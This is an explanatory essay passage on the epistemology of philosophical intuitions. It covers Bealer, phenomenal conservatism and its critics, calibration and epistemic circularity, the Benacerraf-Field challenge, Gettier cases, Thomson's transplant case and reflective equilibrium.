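A course handout, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), explains the second step with Bealer's example of a woman who starts using a new word, "multigon". She applies it to closed, straight-sided figures with five or more sides, but has never considered triangles or rectangles. Someone then asks her whether these are multigons. Suppose she fully possesses the concept. If a multigon is any closed, straight-sided figure, they will seem to her to be multigons, and if a multigon must have at least five sides, they will seem not to be. If her intuitions would still be wrong after ideal reflection, Bealer would say that she didn't fully possess the concept.

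On this account, intuitions that come from prejudice or wishful thinking are not guaranteed to be true, because these are poor conditions for thinking. The same goes for an intuition distorted by a theory, if better reflection would remove the distortion. But it is hard to know when conditions are good enough or when someone fully possesses a concept. The handout raises the concern that Bealer comes close to saying that moral intuitions are evidence if they are reliable, and reliable if people fully understand morality. Ross and Sidgwick could each claim that understanding. Bealer also relies on his own intuitions about evidence and concepts, so he has to assume that he already possesses those concepts well enough.

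Someone could know that most intuitions are true without knowing which ones are. If 90 out of 100 were true, the 10 false ones could include every intuition that philosophers argue about.

### Introspection and logic

Declan Smithies accepts that perceptual seemings justify beliefs on their own. But in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism* he rejects the claim, which he attributes to Huemer, that *all* justification comes from seemings. He thinks this claim wrongly treats introspection, inference and a priori reasoning as if they worked like perception.

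He borrows an experiment on introspection from Sydney Shoemaker. You hold up both hands and shift your attention from one to the other, then from your visual experience of one hand to your visual experience of the other. Shoemaker argued that all you do differently the second time is think about your experiences. If so, you don't learn about your experiences from a further appearance of them, the way you learn about your hands from how they look.

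If there were such further appearances, they could be misleading. A professor might see his office in the ordinary way while it seems to him that he is having the visual experience of playing basketball. According to phenomenal conservatism, he would be justified in believing that he is having the basketball experience. Smithies thinks that anyone so wrong about his own experience would be irrational.

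Huemer suggests that conscious states may be their own appearances, so that being in pain and seeming to be in pain would be the same thing. This would rule out the professor's mistake. Smithies rejects the general view that experiences present themselves in this way, because it leads to an infinite regress. If it seems to someone that she has hands, it must also seem to her that it seems so, and so on without end.

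Smithies's objection about logic is stronger. Suppose it clearly seems to someone that "if it is raining, the match is off; the match is off; so it is raining" is a good inference, and that modus ponens is a bad one. Phenomenal conservatism implies that this person is justified in reasoning this way all the time. Huemer can plausibly say that a skilled mathematician may be justified in relying on a subtle fallacy, but someone who got the simplest inferences backwards would be grossly irrational. Huemer can't solve the problem by appealing to defeaters, because on his view only another seeming could defeat these. Boghossian might say that such a person lacks the concept *if*. Smithies replies that someone can make enough mistakes to be irrational without losing the concept.

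Smithies proposes instead that everyone's evidence conclusively supports every truth of logic, even those that don't seem true to them. On his view, a perfectly rational person would never be wrong about logic, and ordinary people are more rational the closer they come to this ideal. That explains what is wrong with the backwards reasoner, but it doesn't help Ross, whose principle about promises isn't a truth of logic. Smithies gives no general rule for deciding which other truths everyone's evidence supports in this way. He also denies that intuitions have the special force that allows perceptual experiences to justify beliefs.

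### Noticing that it only seems true

A walker sees a dog on the trail in front of her. While she is thinking about the dog, she has no reason to wonder whether to trust her eyes. If she then notices that she is having a visual experience of a dog, she realises that the experience is only a representation, which could be mistaken. McCain and Moretti argue that the experience then loses its "forcefulness", the feeling that it reveals how things really are, and can no longer justify her belief by itself. She may still be justified, but only if something else supports the experience.

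If this is right, phenomenal conservatism does little to help philosophers defend their intuitions, because anyone who says "I have the intuition that p" has already noticed the intuition as a state of her own mind.

But seemings probably do not lose their force so easily. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who have measured them, and the principle about sets still seems true to the logician. If a claim can still seem true to someone who knows it is false, other claims can probably still seem true to someone who notices that they seem true.

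In earlier work, McCain and Moretti give an argument that does not depend on how the experience feels. If the walker could still rely on her experience after noticing that she is having it, she could reason that there is a dog, that she has an experience of a dog, and therefore that her experience is accurate. This seems too easy a way to check her eyesight. Phenomenal conservatives could accept the result, but it is uncomfortable.

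McCain and Moretti defend an alternative called phenomenal explanationism. They hold that a seeming justifies a belief if the truth of the belief is an indispensable part of the best explanation of the seeming, given all the person's evidence. The walker doesn't have to think of the explanation herself. The best explanation of her experience is that she sees a dog, and this remains so when she notices the experience. If the hopeful prospector's evidence shows that his hopes often mislead him, those hopes may explain his impression just as well as the presence of gold would.

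Phenomenal explanationism has less clear implications for intuitions. A dog can cause an experience of a dog, but the number 2 doesn't cause anyone to think that it is greater than 1. Ross's upbringing might explain why promises seem binding to him, whether or not they are. A defender of intuitions who uses this account would have to show that the truth of such claims helps explain why they seem true.

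### How much an intuition counts for

None of these accounts implies that having an intuition settles a question.

| Account | What gives an intuition its weight | How much justification |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal conservatism | The claim seems true | Some, and more if it seems true more strongly |
| Bengson | The intuition presents the claim as true | Some, and more if the intuition is clear than if it is hazy |
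| Chudnoff | The person also seems aware of what makes the claim true | Some, unless something defeats it |
| Bealer | Full possession of concepts connects intuitions with the truth | Basic evidence, most dependable for elementary claims |
| Phenomenal explanationism | The claim's truth helps to explain why it seems true | Some, and enough for knowledge if the person seems aware of what makes it true |

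In Bengson's example, Professor Smith has the intuition that zombies are possible, although she is convinced that everything is physical. Suppose her arguments leave her 95 per cent confident that zombies are impossible, so the odds that they are possible are 1 to 19. Suppose she also thinks she would be three times as likely to have this intuition if zombies were possible as if they weren't. That raises the odds to 3 to 19, and her confidence that zombies are possible from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. The intuition gives her a reason to think they are possible, but she should still think they probably aren't. A colleague who started at 50 per cent and gave the intuition the same weight would end at 75 per cent.

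Once a proof shows that the principle about sets leads to a contradiction, the logician's intuition gives it almost no support, however strongly the principle still seems true. Professor Smith's arguments, by contrast, outweigh her intuition without showing that it was worthless.

The result depends heavily on the number three. If Professor Smith thought she would be just as likely to have the intuition whether or not zombies were possible, the odds would stay at 1 to 19. Huemer would say that she can trust her intuition without evidence that it is reliable, as long as she has no evidence against it. But she can't check whether three is the right number by looking up how often such intuitions have been right, as she could with a weather forecast.

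## Perception and abstract intuition compared

People trust their senses without independent proof too, so defenders of intuition ask why they should not trust Sidgwick's principle if it seems true to them.

This is Reid's parity argument for trusting the senses, applied to intuition. But perception may have advantages over intuition. We can't stop relying on it, and we mostly agree about what we perceive. We can check one sense against another, and we often discover our mistakes. The things we perceive also affect our eyes and ears, whereas numbers and moral principles do not.

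### Galileo's telescope

When philosophers adjust their theories to fit their intuitions, they do much the same thing as scientists who adjust theories to fit observations. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, argued that the philosophers' method gets its authority from this resemblance. In science, that authority depends on confidence in the observations. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The right response was to calibrate the telescope by pointing it at things whose size and shape people already knew.

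Cummins thought that nobody could do this for intuition. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. We should trust a source of evidence only if we can calibrate it.
2. To calibrate intuitions about fairness, we would need to know what is fair without relying on intuition.
3. Only a fully worked-out theory of fairness could tell us that.
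4. If we had such a theory, we would no longer need the intuitions.
5. So intuition is "epistemologically useless, since it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

The usual reply is that perception as a whole fails the same test. An optician checks your sight by comparing your answers with the letters on a chart, but she knows what the letters are by looking at them. Another optician could test her eyes, but he would have to use his own. Galileo's contemporaries also knew the shapes of towers by sight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if every source needed calibration by another, the second would need a third, and so on. Either no belief is justified or the calibration requirement is false. The requirement is also a claim about justification, and it is hard to see what could support it except an intuition.

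The fourth step is doubtful too. Galileo tested his telescope on towers, not on lunar mountains, and one of his critics, Martin Horky, used this against him. Galileo needed some reason to think that the telescope worked the same way on both. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues think that philosophers could in principle calibrate intuition like this, by checking some intuitions and explaining why others should be equally good, but can't yet.

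Irikefe is more hopeful about realistic stories. Suppose a man reads the correct time from a watch that, unknown to him, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. If people are good at telling who knows what in daily life, and use the same ability when they read this story, they are probably right that he doesn't know the time. Irikefe would not rely on their reactions to a story about a man whose brain has been altered by rays from space. This seems reasonable for knowledge, because people often find out that somebody they relied on for directions didn't know the way. It helps less with Sidgwick's principle, because nobody has checked answers about whose good matters to start from.

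### Crystal balls and gas gauges

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) looked for a way to confirm perception without using it. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. You can look again, but then you rely on sight. You can set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photograph. With a sufficiently advanced science of ecology, you might calculate that a goldfinch must have been there, as astronomers calculated the position of Neptune, but the ecologists would have got their data by observation. Appealing to successful predictions has the same problem, because we find out by looking that they succeeded.

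Suppose I check a large sample of perceptual beliefs, find that 97 per cent are true, and conclude that perception is reliable. My argument is epistemically circular, like Reid's appeal to general consent, because I rely on perception to establish the premises. It isn't circular in the way that "p, therefore p" is, because my conclusion is not one of my premises.

Alston argued that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If, as Pryor thinks, people can be justified in believing what they see without first being justified in believing that sight is reliable, then they can be justified in believing the premises and can draw the conclusion. They take perception to be reliable in practice, but they don't use this as a premise. The argument can't persuade people who really doubt their senses, because they will doubt the premises too.

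But a fortune-teller can argue in the same way. She sees in her crystal ball that it will rain on Monday. On Tuesday she consults the ball about Monday's weather and sees rain. After a year she announces a perfect record. In a later passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston admits that if crystal-gazing is reliable, its record can show that it is. He says this answer offers "a stone instead of bread" to those of us who wanted to know which sources to trust.

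Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne suggests that the fault is more than a failure to persuade. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's gas gauge is reliable, though it is. She looks at it, sees "F", and believes both that it reads "F" and that the tank is full. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge has always been right. Nobody has challenged her, yet she has plainly learned nothing about the gauge. If she was justified in believing each reading, Alston's account has trouble explaining why she has learned nothing. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that his view has more serious problems than he realised.

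Defenders of intuition sometimes say that it has an advantage over perception. Perception can show us a tree but never that we are justified in believing in the tree, whereas it can seem true on reflection that intuitions justify beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that intuition may therefore be the only source that can support itself. This isn't much of an advantage, since a fortune-teller would have no more reason to trust her crystal ball if the words "trust this ball" appeared in it.

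We dismiss crystal balls because we can check their forecasts against the weather, and the forecasts do badly. Intuitions about abstract matters seldom conflict with what we see or remember, mostly because we can't check them this way. We can't see or remember, for instance, whether one person's good matters as much as another's. The lack of conflict therefore supports these intuitions only weakly.

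### Whether touch can confirm sight

Brian Weatherson pointed out that perception divides into several senses, which we can use to check one another, and that it is hard to see how to divide intuition in the same way. Irikefe answers that checking the senses against one another is still circular. If nobody has calibrated touch, using it to check sight is like using one untested thermometer to check another.

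Both are partly right. Suppose someone puts 20 small wooden balls and cubes in a bag. She feels each one, decides its shape, then takes it out and looks. If sight and touch had no connection with the shapes or with each other, they would agree about half the time, and the chance of their agreeing on all 20 would be less than one in a million. In fact they nearly always agree. To know this, she needs her memory and some awareness of how things look and feel to her, but she doesn't need to assume that either sense is accurate.

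The obvious explanation for the agreement between her senses is that both respond to the shapes, but she could also be a brain in a vat whose experiences are coordinated by a scientist. Cross-checking therefore does not refute a sceptic, and it would not satisfy Cummins's demand. It does count against the possibility that the senses are unconnected with anything and with each other, and unlike Roxanne's test, it could have revealed a disagreement.

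Arithmetic allows similar checks. Someone can add 48 and 37 by adding the tens and the units, or by moving 2 across to get 50 and 35, and she gets 85 both ways. She can also use a calculator or count pebbles. (Pebbles test her calculation more than they test arithmetic itself. If she put 48 and 37 together and counted 84, she would conclude that she had lost one.)

Sidgwick could compare his principle with his judgements about particular cases. But the same upbringing could have shaped both, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between sight and touch.

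### Finding out that we were wrong

A tall man who misjudges a doorway soon discovers his mistake. Irikefe quotes the philosopher Avner Baz, who says that people who misperceive things are liable to bump their heads against reality, whereas a philosopher who misjudges an imaginary case risks only bumping his head "against the philosophical consensus".

Irikefe replies that contact with reality doesn't always make people more accurate. In a 2017 survey, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the half-empty scene at Trump's inauguration, compared with 3 per cent of non-voters. This shows that people can ignore what is in front of them. The difference Baz noticed remains, however, because anyone who doubted the answer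 could count the people in the photographs.

Philosophers and mathematicians do discover that some intuitions are false, as when the principle that every condition determines a set led to a contradiction. But a false intuition that is consistent may never be discovered this way. If egoism is false but consistent, its supporters can go on believing it without meeting the kind of obstacle, such as a doorway, that can reveal an error in perception.

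### What 1,785 philosophers believe

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. The percentages below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, include people who only lean towards an answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer or reject the options, so the rows don't add up to 100.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternatives |
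|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world? | Yes, and we can know about it: 79.5% | Idealism: 6.6%; scepticism: 5.4% |
| Can a contradiction be true? | No: 71.4% | Some are true: 12.4% |
| Is moral realism correct? | Yes: 62.1% | No: 26.1% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism: 59.2% | Yes, but it is not compatible: 18.8%; no: 11.2% |
| Does everything have a sufficient reason? | No: 45.7% | Yes: 35.9% |
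| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | No: 41.9% | Yes: 38.4% |
| Which general approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, based on good character: 37.0% | Deontology, based on duties: 32.1%; consequentialism, based on results: 30.6% |

The external world drew more agreement than any of the abstract questions in the table. But the figures are a poor measure of how evident a claim is. In the same survey, 81.7 per cent said that abortion in the first three months of pregnancy is permissible in ordinary circumstances, slightly more than accepted the external world, though few would conclude that this moral claim is more evident than the existence of physical objects.

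The figure of 79.5 per cent also understates how far people agree about perception. An idealist philosopher who denies that tables are material still uses them as everyone else does. Philosophers disagree much more about why we should believe in the external world. No reply to scepticism had more than 23 per cent support.

Arithmetic follows the same pattern. The survey offered five accounts of the foundations of mathematics, and the most popular got 21.2 per cent. It didn't include a question about whether 7 + 5 = 12, but philosophers who disagree about the nature of numbers still add them in the same way.

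In ethics, the disagreement extends to particular cases. When asked whether one ought to push a man off a bridge if this would save five others, 56.0 per cent of respondents said no and 22.0 per cent said yes. These answers are opinions and may not match intuitions, since some who said yes may still find that pushing *seems* wrong. But a disagreement about the bridge is harder to settle than one about the total of a bill.

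### How beliefs could match facts that cause nothing

When we see a hand, light from it helps cause our belief that it is there, whereas the number 7 doesn't cause anything. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf argued that if numbers exist independently of us, it is hard to see how anyone could know about them. He assumed a causal theory of knowledge, which says that knowing about something requires a causal connection with it. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, explains that nearly all philosophers have since rejected this theory, partly because it doesn't fit our knowledge of general truths. Alvin Goldman, who proposed the theory, never meant it to apply to mathematics.

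Hartry Field restated the problem without the theory:

1. Suppose that our mathematical beliefs are mostly true, and that we have some justification for them.
2. Then our beliefs match the facts about numbers remarkably well.
3. If it seems impossible in principle to explain this match, that undermines our justification.
4. It does seem impossible, because numbers don't influence our beliefs and our beliefs don't influence numbers.
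5. So we have a reason to give up these beliefs, or at least the view that they describe independent objects.

This is often called the Benacerraf-Field challenge. Baras (2020) notes in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable* that philosophers have raised it for ethics and even logic.

Appealing to parity with perception isn't enough to answer Field. Scientists can explain why perception is reliable by describing how eyes work and why animals with better eyesight survived. They rely on perception to do this, but Field similarly allows mathematicians to assume that their theorems are true. He asks only for an explanation of how they came to believe so many truths.

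One reply is that a psychological explanation of the beliefs is enough. Suppose psychologists explain why people believe that 2 + 2 = 4. Since 2 + 2 could not have been anything else, they have explained why people hold a belief that must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that, because this belief could not have been false, it makes little sense to ask whether we would still have held it if it were.

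Suppose, however, that a man tosses a coin to decide whether each of 50 large numbers is prime, and is right every time. Physics can explain how each toss landed, and each number is either necessarily prime or necessarily not prime. Together these facts guarantee that he was right, but we would still want to know how he did it. The match between beliefs and truths may remain just as puzzling after we have explained the beliefs and noted that the truths are necessary.

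A defender of the reply can say that the coin could easily have landed differently, whereas people could not easily have believed that 2 + 2 = 5. Clarke-Doane develops this idea. A belief is *safe* if the person could not easily have been wrong when forming it in the same way. If mathematical truths could not have been different, our mathematical beliefs are unsafe only if we could easily have had different ones. Evolution may have made some of these beliefs almost inevitable, since an animal that saw two lions enter a cave and one leave would be likely to die if it concluded that the cave was empty.

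In this example, arithmetic also helps to explain the match, because the animal's conclusion is dangerous exactly when there is one lion left. Clarke-Doane admits that evolution most clearly accounts for beliefs about the numbers of things around us, not about numbers themselves. To extend the explanation to pure mathematics, we would have to argue that pure mathematics belongs to the best general theory of such facts. Even that would leave some questions open, such as the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite collection is intermediate in size between the whole numbers and the points on a line. People who believe in independent mathematical facts typically endorse neither the hypothesis nor its denial, because neither clearly belongs to the best theory.

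Mark Balaguer offers a more radical answer, that every consistent mathematical theory is true of some mathematical objects. Mathematicians then need only avoid contradictions to describe something correctly. This suits geometry, where we can accept or reject the parallel postulate. It would not help Sidgwick and the egoist, because even if each had a consistent theory that was true of its own kind of "ought", Bloggs would still have to decide what to do with the medicine.

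Sidgwick's principle also lacks the kind of support that the lion example gives to arithmetic. People could easily have held a different belief about whose good matters, and many do hold one, so his belief may be unsafe even if the principle is a necessary truth.

### Arithmetic, free will and value

These differences make it misleading to treat intuitions about abstract matters as a single source.

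| | Perception | Elementary arithmetic | Free will | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people give it up in practice? | No | Hardly, if they count or shop | They can give up a theory of it, but still treat some choices as open | They can reject Sidgwick's principle, but hardly the idea that their own agony is bad |
| Do they agree? | Almost always, about ordinary objects | Almost always, about small sums | No | On some cases, but not on others or on general theories |
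| Can they check it by other means? | Yes, with other senses and instruments | Yes, with other methods and by counting | Not the principles about what freedom requires | Not the basic principles |
| Do they find and correct errors? | Constantly | Usually quickly | Mainly when principles conflict | Mainly when principles conflict or rest on false facts |
| Does the subject matter affect them? | Yes | Numbers don't, but numbers of things do | Choices do, but what freedom requires doesn't | Pain does; whether its badness does is disputed |

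According to one principle, a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise. If neuroscientists discovered exactly what caused someone to take a biscuit, a philosopher who accepts this principle might conclude that she wasn't free. Another might accept all the scientists' findings and still say that she was free, because she did what she wanted and nobody forced her. Examining her brain more closely won't settle which philosopher is right about what freedom requires.

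Moral disagreements often depend partly on facts. If two people disagree about a tax because they expect it to affect the poor differently, they can wait and see what effects it has. But if they agree about the effects and disagree about how much the poor matter, they are in the same position as the philosophers arguing about the biscuit.

A person who trusts her senses would therefore be inconsistent if she rejected elementary arithmetic because it hasn't been proved, since arithmetic has nearly all the advantages of perception. She would also be inconsistent if she rejected Sidgwick's principle *only* because nobody has proved it. But she can consistently give the principle much less weight than she gives to her eyesight, because she has fewer ways to find out if it is wrong. Her intuition still has some value, since a claim can be true even if nobody can check it. But an egoist can trust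 his eyes as much as she trusts hers and consistently reject the principle.

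## How philosophers argue from intuitions

Philosophers often argue from intuitions by using the method of cases. They describe a particular situation, judge what is true in it, and use that judgement to test a general theory. The situations are usually imaginary, so the philosopher can choose which features to include. Philosophers seldom ask readers to accept a general principle just by thinking about it, as Sidgwick did.

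### Ten coins

The best-known example is *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963), a paper of less than three pages. It attacks the theory that a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Gettier found versions of this theory in the work of two leading contemporaries, Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and thought Plato might have accepted it too.

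In Gettier's story, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. So his conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it, but he doesn't know it, because he is right only by luck.

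Gettier assumed without argument that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones. He also assumed, also without argument, that if a person is justified in believing one thing and deduces another from it, she is justified in believing the second. A philosopher who rejected either assumption could deny that Smith's conclusion is justified, and the story would then not be a counterexample to the theory.

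With the assumptions in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone could be in Smith's position.
2. Anyone in Smith's position has a justified true belief but lacks knowledge.
3. So someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge.
4. If knowledge were justified true belief, nobody could.
5. So knowledge is not justified true belief.

Hardly anyone doubts line 1, and line 4 only states what the theory implies. Line 2 expresses the intuition. It must be about people in a position like Smith's, since Smith himself doesn't exist, but philosophers disagree about exactly what it means.

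### Filling in the story

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* begins with a reading on which line 2 means that, *necessarily*, anyone in Smith's position has a justified true belief without knowledge. This reading best suits philosophers who think intuition reveals necessary truths.

This is false, because some of the details Gettier left out matter. As Williamson wrote in a passage quoted in *Thought experiments and the problem of deviant realizations*, "In philosophy, examples can almost never be described in complete detail". Suppose the president's secretary knows who will get the job and has seen him empty his pockets. She tells Smith, "I can't say who it is, but he has ten coins in his pocket." Smith still hears the president's assurance, counts Jones's coins and draws his conclusion, just as in Gettier's story. But the secretary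 has given him a second, good source for the conclusion, so he knows it.

Other additions take away Smith's justification. Malmgren (2011), in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements*, describes a similar story in which Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he has seen Jones driving one. She then adds to the story that Smith has good reason to think he hallucinates people driving Fords to work. This makes his belief unjustified, so the case is no longer a counterexample to the theory.

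Williamson reads line 2 as a counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if something else were true. It then says that if someone were in Smith's position, she would have a justified true belief without knowledge. To evaluate a counterfactual, we consider the situations most like the actual world. "If you dropped that glass, it would break" can be true even though somebody could have put a mattress on the floor. Similarly, the possibility of a helpful secretary usually doesn't make line 2 false.

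But suppose we discovered that a real job applicant had once gone through everything in Gettier's story, and that a secretary had tipped him off. Williamson's counterfactual would then be false, because the situation that fits the story and is most like the actual world would be the actual world itself, where the applicant knew. Malmgren makes this objection by imagining an uncle Smith who matches the Ford story but has reason to think he hallucinates. She points out that hearing about him wouldn't make us withdraw our judgement about the original story. We would say that he wasn't the sort of person its author meant.

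Williamson (2009), in *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg*, answers that we can easily fix such problems by adding to the story, for example that Smith has no other information about the coins. Scientists constantly correct small errors like these, and he sees no reason to expect thought experiments to be free of them. His answer seems sensible, since the theory is false if even one possible person has a justified true belief without knowledge. On this view, though, whether Gettier's original wording works depends partly on what has happened in the actual world, which some might have thought philosophers could ignore.

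Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis try to save the claim about necessity by treating Gettier's example as fiction. More is true in a story than its author writes down. Readers of a novel assume the heroine has a liver, even if nobody mentions it. Perhaps it is also true in Gettier's story that nobody tipped Smith off. In that case, necessarily, if everything true in the story happens, someone has a justified true belief without knowledge.

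Williamson objects that readers don't settle all these details. In one of Ichikawa's stories, a woman looks at a clock at 8:28 and believes what it shows, though it stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Williamson points out that readers who judge that she doesn't know the time haven't considered whether she knows she has a rare condition that prevents her from reading a clock as showing 8:28 when it isn't 8:28. If the content of the story depended on how each reader would fill such gaps, two readers who gave different verdicts might be thinking of different stories rather than disagreeing. A reader could also defend any verdict by saying, "I can't be wrong about this; it's just how I'm envisaging the case". Williamson thinks only a very foolish philosopher would say this about a difficult example in ethics.

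Malmgren proposes a weaker reading of line 2, that someone *could* be in Smith's position and have a justified true belief without knowledge. No secretary or uncle can make this false, and line 3 follows from it. Geddes, in *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, thinks this reading is too weak. Suppose a student says that Smith knows about the ten coins. If she means only that someone could be in his position and know, she is right, because a secretary might have tipped him off. Yet she seems to be wrong, and to contradict Gettier. Geddes suggests adding "normally", so that the claim becomes that if someone were in Smith's position, then *normally* he would have a justified true belief without knowledge. One applicant with a tip doesn't refute this, just as one three-legged dog doesn't refute the claim that dogs normally have four legs.

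| What someone in Smith's position... | Does the secretary's tip make this false? | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *must* have: justified true belief without knowledge | Yes, because the tip is possible | Somebody has to add every missing detail that matters |
| *would* have (Williamson) | Only if a real person in Smith's position got such a tip | It depends on what happens in the actual world |
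| *could* have (Malmgren) | No | People who disagree about Smith could both be right |
| *would normally* have (Geddes) | Only if such tips were normal | It depends on what is normal |

Geddes accepts that what is normal can vary. If nearly everyone rented their cars, seeing Jones in a Ford would be poor evidence that he owned it, and people would rightly give a different verdict on the Ford story. In some other examples, missing details do not affect the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people whose inner lives have always been exactly like ours but whom a demon deceives. If they are justified in their beliefs, it is hard to think of a further detail that would change this.

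Williamson likes the counterfactual reading partly because it makes the method of cases less mysterious. People constantly judge things like "if the rock had fallen five seconds later, it would have hit me", and he thinks they use the same ability to judge that Smith wouldn't know. The example can also be real. In *Reply to Dennett, Knobe, Kuznetsov, and Stoljar on Philosophical Methodology* (2019), he reports tricking lecture audiences into situations like Smith's.

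A course handout, *Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* (2007), doubts that this removes the mystery. People who wonder how anyone could know about God will wonder just as much how anyone could know that "if God were angry, he would send a flood", because they doubt our knowledge of God rather than our ability to reason with "if". The handout adds that someone who watches a real act and thinks "that was wrong" isn't using a counterfactual, but we can still ask how she knows it was wrong.

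### The surgeon and the five patients

Judith Jarvis Thomson's transplant case, from 1976, is a moral example of the same method. Five patients will soon die unless each gets a different organ. A healthy woman who could supply all five organs has come to the hospital for a routine check-up. A surgeon could secretly kill her and save the five. Most people have the intuition that this would be wrong. But act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if it maximises well-being, seems to imply that the surgeon should do it:

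1. A surgeon could be in this situation.
2. If a surgeon were in it, killing the woman would maximise well-being but be wrong.
3. So an act could maximise well-being and be wrong.
4. So act utilitarianism is false.

Unstated details can affect the verdict in this case too. If the public found out, sick people might avoid hospitals and many more might die. Killing the woman would then not maximise well-being, and a utilitarian could agree that it was wrong. Specifying that the killing is secret helps to exclude this possibility. The woman might also be planning to blow up a school that afternoon, in which case killing her might not be wrong. Malmgren gives a similar example about pushing a man in front of a trolley, or tram, to save others. The usual description does not rule out that the push would start a riot in which fifty people die.

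Philosophers can repair the surgeon story as easily as Gettier's, but the argument from it has been less decisive. Many utilitarians admit that killing the woman *seems* wrong but say that it would be right in the exact circumstances described. Few defenders of the justified true belief theory said anything like this about Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is because the theory had little intuitive appeal of its own, and philosophers had accepted it because it fitted the cases they had thought of. Once it failed to fit one, they had little reason to keep it. Utilitarians can also weigh general principles, such as Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence, against the intuition about the surgeon.

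### Adjusting principles and judgements

A person is in reflective equilibrium when her principles and her judgements about particular cases agree, after she has adjusted each to fit the other. Nelson Goodman described this process of adjustment for rules of reasoning in 1955. He thought we give up a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls gave reflective equilibrium its name and applied the method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from "considered judgements", which a person makes calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain from the answer.

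Suppose a doctor, Clara, believes that doctors should save as many lives as they can. She has five doses of a drug. One patient needs all five doses, and five others need one each. Clara judges that she should save the five, as her principle implies. She also judges that the surgeon must not kill the woman, which conflicts with her principle. She could resolve the conflict in at least three ways:

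| Principle | The drug | The surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Save as many people as possible | Save the five | Kill the woman |
| Save as many people as possible without killing anyone | Save the five | Don't kill the woman |
| Don't kill, and give everyone an equal chance of rescue, whatever the numbers | Toss a coin | Don't kill the woman |

In 1977, John Taurek defended a view like the last one. All three are consistent, so Clara cannot use the method to choose among them. She has to decide which of her beliefs she is least willing to give up, and another doctor might decide differently.

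Clara will probably prefer the second option, because it keeps both of her judgements. But suppose she then hears about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless the driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. She thinks the driver is allowed to do this, but her new principle forbids it, because he would be killing someone. She now has to change her principle again or change her mind about the driver.

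So far Clara has considered only her own principles and judgements, which is the narrow form of reflective equilibrium. In the wide form, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories about people and societies. She might read Rawls's objection that utilitarians treat a group as if it were one person. One person can sensibly accept a loss for a greater gain, but the woman in the hospital gains nothing when five strangers survive. This gives Clara a reason beyond how the case strikes her to keep her judgement about the surgeon. A utilitarian might answer that if one death is bad, five deaths are worse, whoever dies.

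The method also seems to leave consistent prejudices in place. A man raised to despise foreigners may judge in every case that they matter less, and accept the general principle that they do. He is already in narrow reflective equilibrium and has nothing to adjust. Starting only from considered judgements may not help, because he can make these judgements calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that the method might only reshuffle our prejudices. He argued that making beliefs fit together doesn't make them credible unless some were credible to begin with.

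Wide reflective equilibrium can help correct a man's prejudice if it depends on a factual mistake. If he thinks foreigners feel less pain, doctors can show him that he is wrong. But if he believes his own people matter more, he can reject every principle that conflicts with this and remain consistent.

Defenders of the method can rightly say that everyone has to start from what they already believe, but scientists also make observations, which may not fit their beliefs. Williamson argues that describing science as a search for reflective equilibrium, without mentioning observation and experiment, would be "to miss half the picture". He thinks that philosophers who describe their own method this way also ignore where their evidence comes from. In his view, philosophers can use everything they know as evidence, including science and common sense. The prejudiced man can't use his belief that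 foreigners matter less, because he doesn't know it. This gives the right result, but he thinks he does know it, and we still need a reason that would show him otherwise.

### Whether philosophers use intuitions at all

Some philosophers deny that intuitions play the role I have described. Cappelen, in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, argues that philosophers don't characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence. He complains that almost everyone writing about philosophical method assumes without checking that they do. If someone claimed that philosophers tend to eat carrots while writing about thought experiments, he says, we would want evidence about their eating habits.

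Cappelen first studied how philosophers use words like "intuitive". Philosophers use these words loosely, sometimes just to make a claim more tentative, and he concluded that the words don't refer to a source of evidence. He then read famous texts that philosophers treat as models of arguing from intuition. He looked for judgements that came with a special feeling, that rested only on competence with concepts, or that justified other claims while needing no justification themselves. He found no good evidence of any of these.

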